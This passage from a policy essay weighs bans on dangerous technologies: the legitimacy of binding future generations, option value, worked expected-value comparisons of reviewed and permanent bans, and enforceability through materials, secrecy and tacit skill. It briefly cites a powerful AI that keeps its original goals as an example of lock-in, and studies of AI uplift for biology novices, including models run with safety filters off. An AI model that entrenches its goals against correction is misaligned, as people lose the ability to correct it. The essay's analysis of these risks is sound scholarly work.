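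Gosseries calls this "enforcement through deprivation", where the living remove some of the means later people could use to break a rule. He gives opposition to research on some forms of AI or geoengineering as a typical example. He admits that this stretches the idea of enforcement, which normally means detecting and punishing offences. But it can be more effective than ordinary enforcement. He observes that destroying an island keeps people off it much more certainly than forbidding them to land.

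Beckman could accept all this and still deny that it is a case of ruling. He argues in his 2025 article that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. In an earlier chapter, *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), he contends that unborn people can neither create nor amend constitutions, and that justice, rather than democratic legitimacy, should therefore guide decisions that affect them. If so, destroying the virus deprives nobody of a vote they were entitled to, though it can still be unjust.

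Gosseries doubts that the distinction between jurisdictional sovereignty and effective power deserves much weight. He asks why it should matter whether a rule or a physical fact restricts our freedom if both restrict it equally. It would be strange to need democratic legitimacy to decide the colour of future people's ice cream but not to decide whether humankind survives. This is a good point, and it affects how to impose a ban. Destruction leaves later parliaments' jurisdictional sovereignty intact but takes away their effective power. A drafter who prefers it because it leaves them legally free has chosen the method that may leave them least able to act.

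Permissive laws can take away later generations' effective power too. Gosseries cites a March 2021 order of the German Constitutional Court on the country's climate act. The court found that the emissions allowed until 2030 would leave so few options for reducing emissions afterwards that practically every type of freedom was in jeopardy. The act had shifted the burden from people in the 2020s onto their successors. A government that lets a dangerous technology spread may similarly leave later people with full authority to regulate it but no means of doing so.

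### Binding the next generation for the sake of later ones

Rose argues that leaving the next generation completely free, even out of respect for self-rule, cannot secure the same freedom for everyone who follows, because a generation without restrictions is free to restrict the one after it. If people born in the 2030s are free to release a self-spreading organism, people born in the 2090s may have no say in whether to live with it.

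A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation with free access to some technology has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that ends self-rule for itself and everyone after it. We should then expect about 5.9 of the next ten generations to govern themselves. If a ban cuts the chance to one in fifty, the figure rises to about 9.0. The ban increases self-rule overall unless it takes away more than about a third of each generation's self-rule. Forbidding a single weapon would surely take away far less than that, but a permanent inspectorate with unlimited powers might not.

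Rose's second argument is that the demand for full self-determination contradicts itself. If we refuse to impose values on later people so that they can decide for themselves, we still impose the value of self-determination, and they might be happier with less choice. The argument is clever but not very persuasive, because later people can give up choices they inherit and may be unable to recover choices they don't.

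Rose concludes that the problem of later people's self-determination has no full solution, because each generation inherits its laws, its surroundings and even its membership from earlier ones. He recommends "reflective paternalism". The living will shape later people's lives whether they think about it or not, so they should do it knowingly and take account now of those people's future right to govern themselves. He would protect the basic institutions of democracy but keep other constitutional commitments as few as possible. He rejects Jefferson's proposal that all laws expire after nineteen years because it would leave those institutions unprotected.

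The advice is sensible, but "paternalism" is a misleading name for it, because we can affect people without distrusting their judgement. If every influence on later people counted as paternalism, the word could not help us tell a good ban from a bad one. Rose also does not think that good effects settle the matter. He says that a well-intentioned dictator does not become democratic by looking after his subjects' material well-being. Likewise, a ban that leaves later people safer and richer may still deny them a decision that should have been theirs.

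Rose's argument about the generation after next supports preventing people from making choices that their successors cannot undo, but a ban that nobody can lift is also such a choice. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions double-edged swords because the guarantees that protect later people also restrict their sovereignty. The fact that someone will eventually have to bind someone else is therefore not enough to justify a permanent ban.

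Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, distinguishes making sure that later people inherit certain institutions from constraining how they use them, and both from claiming that they should feel bound by our decisions as a matter of legitimacy. He thinks we have a duty to do the first, and that there may be a case for some constitutional rigidity. He rejects the claim of legitimacy because the words of the living should prevail over the words of the dead. A generation that bans a technology may therefore build an inspectorate and perhaps make repeal somewhat difficult, but it cannot expect obedience just because it came first. It would do better to leave a good argument for the ban, and the evidence for it, so that later people can judge for themselves.

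### Why later people may be better judges

Even a ban that later generations can lift assumes that people alive today should make the first decision, and there is a strong case against this. Later generations will have most of our evidence, plus whatever is discovered after us. They will also know their own circumstances. They may have a vaccine that makes a germ harmless, or face a new disease that only the banned methods could treat, and it would be very hard to write a rule today that is right for both cases. Their values may also be better than ours. Most of us are glad that the parliaments of 1750 did not permanently settle whether slavery was allowed, and people in 2300 may be just as glad if we do not bind them to some conviction of ours.

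*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) supports this case by suggesting that, because our foresight is limited, we might do more good in the long run by making institutions better at improving themselves, through experiment and learning, than by designing a blueprint for the distant future. A permanent ban resembles a blueprint because it fixes an answer and may stop the experiments that would correct it. Yet the paper's examples of lock-in, a state of affairs that later people can no longer change, give some support to bans, because in both examples the arrival of a technology, not a ban on one, prevents later people from correcting our mistakes. One example is a dictatorship that keeps power for a very long time with the help of AI surveillance and life extension. The other is a very powerful AI that keeps the goals it started with.

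Later people's superior knowledge is a good reason to leave a decision to them only if the decision can wait. Suppose people alive today have a 70 per cent chance of judging a technology correctly and their successors would have a 90 per cent chance. Leaving the question open is then better than settling it for ever, unless the chance of a catastrophe before the successors decide exceeds about 22 per cent. A ban that later people can lift may do better than either option, because it reduces the danger while they learn and still lets them decide.

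The case for later judgement also tends to treat a generation as one well-informed person. If a weapon is easy to make, the decision belongs in practice to the most reckless group that can get hold of it, so a wiser average citizen doesn't help much. We also can't count on values improving steadily. Rose gives the example of Germany in 1933, where decisions by people then alive seriously harmed many of those born soon afterwards. Anyone in 1900 who trusted the next generation to have better values would have been badly wrong about much of Europe.

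Later people will know more about a forbidden technology only if somebody continues to study it. A ban that stops all research or destroys all records leaves them with little more evidence than its drafters had. This removes much of the reason for trusting later people's judgement over ours, and the drafters could then defend the ban by citing an ignorance they had caused. Drafters can often avoid this by permitting work on vaccines, detection and the theory of the hazard. Sometimes, though, the only way to find out whether a technology is dangerous is to make it, and then the objection that later people will know more than we do is much weaker. That objection is very strong against a ban on a technology that is still decades away, and against any ban that later people have no way to reconsider.

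### Signs that a protective ban is really paternalistic

Legislators seldom say that they distrust their successors' judgement, so a critic has to look at what a ban covers and whom it binds. A ban is more likely to be paternalistic if it covers uses that endanger only the user. If a law against contagious engineered viruses also forbids adults to take a gene therapy that cannot spread to anyone else, danger to others does not explain that part of the law. There may be an innocent reason, such as that inspectors cannot tell the therapy from the contagious viruses, but the drafters should be able to give it.

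Another useful question is whether supporters would lift the ban if bystanders were completely safe. Supporters who want to protect bystanders should say yes and be able to describe a vaccine or detector that would be good enough. Those who say people shouldn't want the technology anyway are relying on a view about how later people should live.

Exempting people already alive from a ban is also suspicious. *Paternalistic Discrimination* argues that denying only some people's moral power over their own good disrespects them even if they benefit. A law that lets today's adults keep using a technology but forbids it to everyone born after 2030 looks very much like such discrimination. But the article adds that when groups face different risks, a government may have to choose between protecting them equally and equally respecting their power over their own good. If terrorists won't be able to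 afford the equipment until 2060, a ban may reasonably begin then. The date should depend on when the danger to other people rises, not on when a supposedly less sensible generation comes of age.

Bengtson's second condition is a reason to be wary of bans that come too early. If later people could easily pass the ban themselves, in good time and with better information, those who pass it now need to explain why they did not leave the decision to later people. They could justify acting now by showing that waiting would leave too little time, but not by citing a low opinion of later voters. The same applies to secrecy. Those who pass a ban may have to withhold technical details that would help somebody build the weapon, but it is plainly paternalistic to withhold the evidence that the weapon is dangerous because later people might draw the wrong conclusion from it.

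## Weighing the danger against what a ban would cost

Even if a ban protects innocent people and later generations are free to repeal it, it can still be a mistake, because the technology might have done more good than harm. Whoever decides has to compare an uncertain benefit with a disaster that may never happen. They may learn more about both by waiting, but the delay can also do harm.

### The value of waiting

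Economists first analysed this trade-off for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its expected net benefit, so an efficient policy would restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who treat the average of the possible benefits as certain make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

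Once builders have cleared a forest, planners can no longer act on what they learn about it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be kept or converted to farmland. The government knows what the farmland would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If it waits to find out, converting the forest yields 140 in total either way, while keeping it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary.

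Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that commits now to keeping the forest forever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. If it waits and then takes the better course, it can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. Waiting is worth 40 more than permanent preservation because the government can still convert the forest if it proves ordinary.

Option value is usually cited against bulldozing land, but it also counts against a promise never to bulldoze it. A permanent ban on a technology resembles that promise, so option value counts against the ban as well as against an irreversible release. The OECD describes a similar pair of irreversible steps in climate policy, where a government cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions and cannot undo the warming that occurs while it waits.

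In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) state three conditions for the prospect of learning to favour delay: future benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and it must be possible to learn more about the benefits. Delay can then be the best choice even when waiting is costly and the decision-maker is not averse to risk. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein argued that this irreversibility effect fails when today's choice directly changes tomorrow's benefits, as it surely does with most dangerous technologies. Narain and colleagues answer that the effect can hold in those cases too, and that the real exceptions are rather special.

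Option value can be small, and it is zero if nobody can learn anything by waiting. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. So an advocate of delay has to say what people would learn in the meantime and how it could change their minds.

### A worked example

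Suppose a technology will yield 100 units of benefit if people can control it and cost 1,000 if they cannot, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they cannot. These are invented numbers, but they make it possible to compare the choices exactly. Building the technology now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.

A permanent ban is worth 0 if we assume, for the moment, that the world without the technology is otherwise safe. A government could instead ban the technology while researchers study it, and then let reviewers approve or refuse it. Suppose the delay costs a tenth of the benefit, so that a controllable technology yields 90. Let *e* be the chance that the reviewers wrongly approve an uncontrollable technology. If they always approve a controllable one, the reviewed ban is worth

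0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × *e* × 1,000 = 72 − 200*e*.

The permanent ban is better than the reviewed ban only if *e*, the share of uncontrollable technologies that reviewers miss, exceeds 0.36. The reviewed ban is worth 72 if reviewers miss none, 32 if they miss a fifth, and −28 if they miss half. If they approve everything, it is worth −128, which is worse than building now because the delay loses some value without preventing any harm.

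Reviewers can miss a third of the dangerous cases and still be preferable to a permanent ban, because the technology is probably controllable and a permanent ban is certain to lose its benefits. But *e* measures mistakes about technologies that really are uncontrollable, and their faults may be the hardest to find, so a good record of catching obvious faults is weak evidence that *e* is low. Reviewers can also be too strict. If they refuse a quarter of controllable technologies, the reviewed ban is worth 54 − 200*e*, and the permanent ban is better once *e* exceeds 0.27.

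The answer changes at a 5 per cent risk. Building now is worth 45 and the reviewed ban is worth 85.5 − 50*e*, which stays above zero even if the reviewers approve everything, so a permanent ban is never the best option. Waiting for a review is better than building now if *e* is below 0.81.

| Chance that the technology is uncontrollable | Value of building now | Value of a reviewed ban | When a permanent ban beats a reviewed ban |
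|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 − 50*e* | never |
| 10% | −10 | 81 − 100*e* | *e* above 0.81 |
| 20% | −120 | 72 − 200*e* | *e* above 0.36 |
| 50% | −450 | 45 − 500*e* | *e* above 0.09 |

A permanent ban is thus justified only if the risk is high and the reviewers are unreliable. If a technology has an even chance of being uncontrollable, reviewers who miss one uncontrollable technology in ten are already too unreliable to be trusted with the decision.

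Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend something close to the reviewed ban. In their model, a regulator chooses whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that this policy achieves the best outcome for society, whereas a tax on harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each of them expects. The policy depends on the regulator being able to withdraw what it has tested, which is a reasonable assumption for a medical chatbot but not for a germ that might escape during the test.

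### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the worked example, research during the ban makes the reviewers reliable. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, when knowledge improves with time, from learning by doing, when it improves only as people scale the technology up. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can scale back down.

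If people can learn about a harm only through use, this can be a reason to adopt a technology sooner. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption of AI, because people discover problems sooner and can react to them. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible. This is a serious objection to long bans on technologies whose failures are local and repairable. The objection is weak when a single failure could kill a billion people, since the survivors would learn about the danger too late to benefit.

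Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit for technologies that people learn about in both ways. The regulator caps how far a technology may grow in each period, based on what people have learned so far. They prove that this limit gives the best guarantee in the worst case, however developers learn. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that regulators would have no reason to abandon later, which is useful because future regulators who are not yet born cannot commit to anything now. But in their model a small amount of a bad technology does only a small amount of harm, which is not true of a plague that one release could start.

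In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that larger benefits can make delay less harmful, contrary to what an advocate of speed might argue. They model a technology that raises economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster growth makes a disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less, because the gains keep growing and most of them lie far in the future. The best policy is then to adopt the technology more slowly. Prohibiting it in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen may also help.

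The worked example gives a milder version of this result. Doubling both the benefit and the loss leaves the critical value of *e* at 0.36, so a bigger benefit doesn't justify moving faster if the loss grows in proportion. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each year without a disaster makes people more confident in the technology, however little they use it. Gans's objection applies wherever that assumption is false.

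Waiting helps only if somebody does useful research in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a cap. In his main scenario, the laboratory's final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all the laboratory's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months available for development in the scenario. Gan takes his figures from forecasters' judgements. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, so the same delay could be very valuable or almost useless.

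### Dangers that remain under a ban

Setting the permanent ban at zero assumes that a world without the technology has no other risks. Suppose a controllable version would avert other dangers, such as natural pandemics, and that never having it means an expected loss of 30, equivalent to a 3 per cent chance of another disaster with a loss of 1,000. The permanent ban is then worth −30. Building now is still worth −120, because a controllable technology would avert the other disaster and an uncontrollable one would cause its own.

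The reviewed ban also has to bear this cost when the reviewers rightly refuse an uncontrollable technology, which happens with probability 0.2(1 − *e*). It is therefore worth

72 − 200*e* − 0.2(1 − *e*) × 30 = 66 − 194*e*.

This equals −30 when *e* is about 0.49, so reviewers can miss nearly half of uncontrollable technologies before a permanent ban becomes the better choice. If they miss 40 per cent, a permanent ban is better by 8 units in the original sum, but the review is better by about 18 once the sum is corrected, so ignoring a danger that seemed small beside the loss of 1,000 would have led to the wrong decision.

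Such dangers also accumulate. An annual risk of one in a thousand reaches 3 per cent after about 30 years and 12 per cent after about 128. At 12 per cent, the permanent ban leads to a loss of 120 and is no better than building now, which seemed reckless. But this calculation assumes that nothing else will reduce the risk for more than a century. If better vaccines would prevent the pandemics anyway, deaths from those pandemics should not be counted against the ban. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence similarly compares the risk of launching with the risks of waiting.

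In his 2019 article, Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had given a 1 per cent chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead to prevent a Nazi monopoly.

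Going ahead would have been indefensible if the alternative had been ten safe years of study, but it might have been defensible, at least for them, given the situation they believed they faced. Their decision would still have imposed the risk on everyone in neutral countries, and two rivals who reason this way can each make the other's fears come true. Comparing a reckless act with the real alternatives can therefore justify it for one side, but it remains just as important to stop both.

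A ban may also leave people exposed to existing versions of the technology. Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful AI system, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a more powerful one. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger of advancing but not the danger of operating current systems. Slowing down without stopping gives those systems more time to cause harm and does not by itself make any advance safer. Supporters of a pause should therefore count the harm that existing systems could do during it.

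An opponent of a ban can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit the technology with every cure it could produce, as if no other method would ever find them. If researchers would find half of those cures anyway, a ban deprives people of only the other half, plus whatever they lose by waiting longer for the first half.

### When banning becomes stagnation

We would lose far more by giving up technology in general than any example of this kind accounts for. Bostrom says it would require nearly ending invention worldwide, which is hardly realistic. If it could be done, he thinks the resulting "permanent stagnation" would itself be an existential catastrophe. He uses that term both for the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and for permanent damage to its potential to achieve anything of value, so humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without anyone being killed.

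The claim that stagnation is comparable to extinction depends on how much of our potential requires new technology. Someone who thinks that people could live equally good lives for ever with today's tools would reject it, and people might still make progress in art, friendship and politics. However, a society that had stopped inventing could not develop defences against new diseases or replace resources that ran out, so it would probably be in danger of extinction as well as stagnation.

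Most narrow bans avoid this objection because people can keep inventing other things. If a government forbids one way of enriching uranium, people can still generate electricity from uranium enriched in other ways, or from sunlight. They can also develop protective technologies sooner, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is "differential technological development." The order matters even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, since a vaccine does much more good if it exists before the germ does.

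A ban that looks narrow can have wide effects. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, and suggests that elastic bands join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. Banning one invention may therefore prevent others. A ban on a single pathogen would block few other inventions, but a ban on all gene editing would affect medicine, farming and much of basic biology. The drafter of a ban should ask which later inventions depend on the forbidden one and whether people could develop them another way.

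Many small bans can also add up to a large one. If each permanent ban closed off 1 per cent of the remaining possibilities for progress, a hundred bans would leave about 37 per cent. No single ban would look like stagnation, which is a good reason to review old bans as well as new ones.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The arithmetic rests on guesses, because nobody can observe how often a technology goes wrong before anyone has built it. Putting an invented 20 per cent into an equation does not make it more reliable, and it is fair to criticise an official who presents the result as a measurement. But refusing to name a probability does not remove the guess, because anyone who chooses between building and banning is acting as if the risk were above or below some threshold.

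Finding that line is often more useful than estimating the risk. With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, building now beats even a permanent ban in a riskless world only if the risk is below one in eleven. People who put the risk at 20 per cent and people who put it at 60 can therefore agree not to build yet. Their disagreement matters much more when they decide whether to allow a review, because the tolerable value of *e* falls from 0.36 at a 20 per cent risk to 0.06 at 60 per cent.

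Another approach does not use the probability that the technology is uncontrollable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers thirteen sets of assumptions about AI safety, which differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and how well it carries over to stronger systems. Under each set, a rule's regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under that rule than under the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. The regulator chooses the rule whose largest regret across the thirteen sets is smallest.

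We can apply this method to the worked example, measuring regret in units of benefit and again assuming a world without other dangers. Building now leaves a regret of 1,000 if the technology is uncontrollable. A permanent ban leaves a regret of 100 if the technology is controllable. The reviewed ban leaves a regret of 10 if the technology is controllable, because of the delay, and an average of 1,000*e* if it is not. The reviewed ban therefore has the smallest worst-case regret only if *e* is below 0.1.

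This is much stricter than 0.36, because the method does not use the assumption that the technology is four times as likely to be controllable as not. That is prudent if we have no idea of the odds, but wasteful if we have some evidence about them. The method saves us from guessing those odds, but we still have to guess *e* and a value for each outcome.

This is an argument against irreversibly building or banning a technology based on the first estimate, not against waiting. The OECD observes that delay may reveal better information about the probabilities, even when nobody knows them at the start.

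### Very large losses at small probabilities

Some opponents of a technology reply that the end of humanity should count as a far greater loss than 1,000. If the loss were a million and everything else stayed the same, the reviewed ban would be better than the permanent one only if reviewers missed fewer than one uncontrollable technology in about 2,800. If the loss were infinite, any chance of a mistake would rule out both the review and the technology, however great the benefit.

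The size of the loss depends heavily on whether we count people who would never be born. Schmidt cites estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that range from 10¹⁴ future people to 10⁴⁵ in scenarios with space settlement or artificial persons. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives on the lowest estimate and 10³⁶ on the highest. A figure that can vary by a factor of 10³¹ because of a guess about space settlement can hardly guide policy. These numbers also rely on the impersonal view, which needs its own defence, as the case of the unanimous gamble showed.

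Even if the loss would be enormous, it does not follow that a permanent ban is best, because other dangers could cause the same loss under the ban. If only catastrophe matters, we should compare each option's chance of catastrophe. In the example with a 3 per cent danger from elsewhere, that chance is 20 per cent if we build now, 3 per cent under a permanent ban, and 0.6 per cent plus 19.4 per cent times *e* under a reviewed ban. The reviewed ban is safest if *e* is below about 0.12, however large the loss. Review can therefore still be worthwhile when the loss is infinite, though reviewers must meet a higher standard.

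A rule that considers only catastrophe has strange results when the difference in risk is tiny. It would require us to give up every medicine discovered this century if that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else. We could avoid fanaticism by ignoring risks below some threshold, but then somebody could divide a large risk into many small ones and ignore them all. It is safer to add up the risks of similar projects before deciding whether they are negligible.

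Very large benefits raise a related problem for economists. Acemoglu and Lensman report that the economist Charles Jones modelled an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. He found that whether people should use it depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether the satisfaction they get from consuming more has an upper limit. If it does, growth can keep making people richer without ever compensating for a large chance of death. Assuming that the loss is unlimited and the benefit limited, or the reverse, decides the answer before any calculation.

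Very small probabilities also deserve suspicion because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Bostrom points out that when physicists calculate a negligible chance that an experiment will destroy the planet, a hidden flaw in their analysis is far more likely than the disaster itself. Suppose they calculate a chance of one in a billion, but one such analysis in ten thousand is badly wrong, and the true risk in those cases is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. This is a reason to have independent teams check the analysis, but it doesn't justify treating every experiment as a possible apocalypse, because the assumed rate of flawed analyses also needs evidence.

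### When precaution forbids everything

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. The strongest form forbids any step that might cause a catastrophe. It therefore forbids building the technology, but it also forbids banning it, because a ban might leave people defenceless against a pandemic that the technology would have stopped. It even forbids doing nothing, since that lets other people build the technology. A rule that forbids every available choice gives no guidance, and people who find it helpful are probably considering only one of the dangers.

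In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes versions of the precautionary principle that are easier to apply. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Thinking in terms of options helps because it gives regulators a specific loss to weigh. In the worked example, delay reduces the expected benefit of a controllable technology from 80 units to 72. A regulator can ask whether what the research might reveal is worth giving up those 8 units, which is much easier to answer than whether the technology is safe enough.

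Both sides can still claim that the harm they fear is irreversible. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. If a patient dies during a ten-year moratorium on a new treatment, the loss is permanent and of the second kind, because a human life is unique.

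The patient's death therefore counts fully as a harm of the moratorium. But people who survive the moratorium can still adopt the treatment, whereas nobody could recall an unstoppable germ after its release. Option value measures this difference in flexibility, and it favours the moratorium only if ten years of research could change the decision. If researchers could learn nothing in that time, patients would die without the delay improving the decision, and the regulator would do better to choose between building and banning on the evidence already available.

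## Whether a technology can be kept out of reach at all

The arguments so far assume that a ban would work. If people who ignore it can still get the technology, everyone else gives up the benefits and nobody is safer. Anyone who wanted a forbidden technology fifty years from now would need materials, equipment, instructions and enough skill to use them. A ban can hold if its enforcers keep even one of these out of reach, provided there is no way to do without it.

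### Materials and equipment

Materials make a good barrier when they are rare and hard to produce. Governments rely on this to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that as many as 45,000 people worked on building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in one year than Canada generated during the entire Second World War. Work on that scale is very hard to hide, but someone who bought or stole the finished material would not have to do it.

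Enforcers can also destroy equipment or refuse to sell it. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that may have been meant to produce plutonium for a weapon. Iraq then had to concentrate on enriching uranium, which is generally harder, and it still had no bomb ten years later. The raid delayed the programme but did not persuade the Iraqi government to give it up.

Germs are harder to control because they multiply, so a thief needs only a tiny sample. For some viruses, a sample may not be necessary. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies that sell synthetic DNA came to check orders for dangerous sequences. The checks were voluntary and had gaps. In 2006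 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London.

The American government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding, but an executive order revoked that requirement in mid-2025. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. They add that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines. As these machines spread, a government can achieve less by supervising a few suppliers.

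### Written knowledge

Once many people have copies of a set of instructions, nobody can realistically get them all back. The American government published a fairly detailed history of its atomic bomb project in 1945, partly so that the public could debate the subject sensibly. In 1979 it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie writes that the attempt failed and backfired, because it drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of the author's guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs.

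Secrecy works best before anything has leaked. Even if no details leak, people can learn a great deal from knowing that something is possible. MacKenzie points out that the Soviet government was not convinced that an atomic bomb was worth an all-out effort until the Americans had exploded theirs. Only a ban imposed before anyone has built the technology can withhold this information too.

### Skill that only practice can teach

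Written instructions are often not enough to build a technology. In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" because building them also requires tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody can. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how, and they teach children by letting them practise. If the people with such a skill die without training successors, the skill is lost even if every document survives.

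MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in computer modelling. They asked how designers work and avoided anything classified. Their newspaper summary of the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reports that American designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but were emphatic that these did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking fast as people retired.

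Test explosions had shown designers when their judgement was wrong. Older staff remembered that during a voluntary three-year halt to testing that began in 1958, people relied more on computers and trusted the results more. One said of the calculations that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left."

The history of the first bombs also supports the argument. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists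 had worked on it. Iraq later had great success buying equipment and documents, but it lacked skilled people.

From this, MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, anyone who wanted one would have to reinvent it. This is plausible, but the evidence does not show how much of the delay was due to missing skills. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with experienced designers. Britain and the Soviet Union both succeeded, which suggests that losing the skill would delay a determined state by several years rather than stop it.

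MacKenzie and Spinardi concede most of this and give three reasons not to overstate their case. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them to persist. They could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry or in work on ordinary military explosives. And there may be a simpler way to make a crude bomb than any state has yet tried, though experts disagree. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down, and think other countries might detect an attempt at reinvention before it succeeded.

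This friction helps more the longer it delays a programme. Suppose that foreign intelligence agencies have a 40 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme. They would have about an 87 per cent chance of discovering a four-year programme before it finished, but only a 40 per cent chance of discovering a one-year programme. A barrier that anyone can eventually overcome can therefore be valuable, provided that somebody is watching and can respond.

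Disarmament would also have to change what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. A country that gives up its warheads but continues to regard them as the mark of a great power still has its main reason to rebuild them.

### What computers and AI have done to the skill barrier

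Some knowledge that looks tacit may just not have been written down yet. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems put into words what expert tutors know about responding to students' mistakes, and novice tutors then used these guidelines. Teaching arithmetic is very different from building weapons, but if AI can do the same for laboratory work, a skill could be preserved even after everyone who had practised it has died.

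According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI can already supply some of the practical expertise usually gained only from hands-on laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI models outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology procedures. However, a written test doesn't measure the ability to carry out a procedure.

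In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to test whether AI models help novices do biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

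Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

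The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, though so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is weak evidence about anyone else, since a trained biologist might know better what to ask. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

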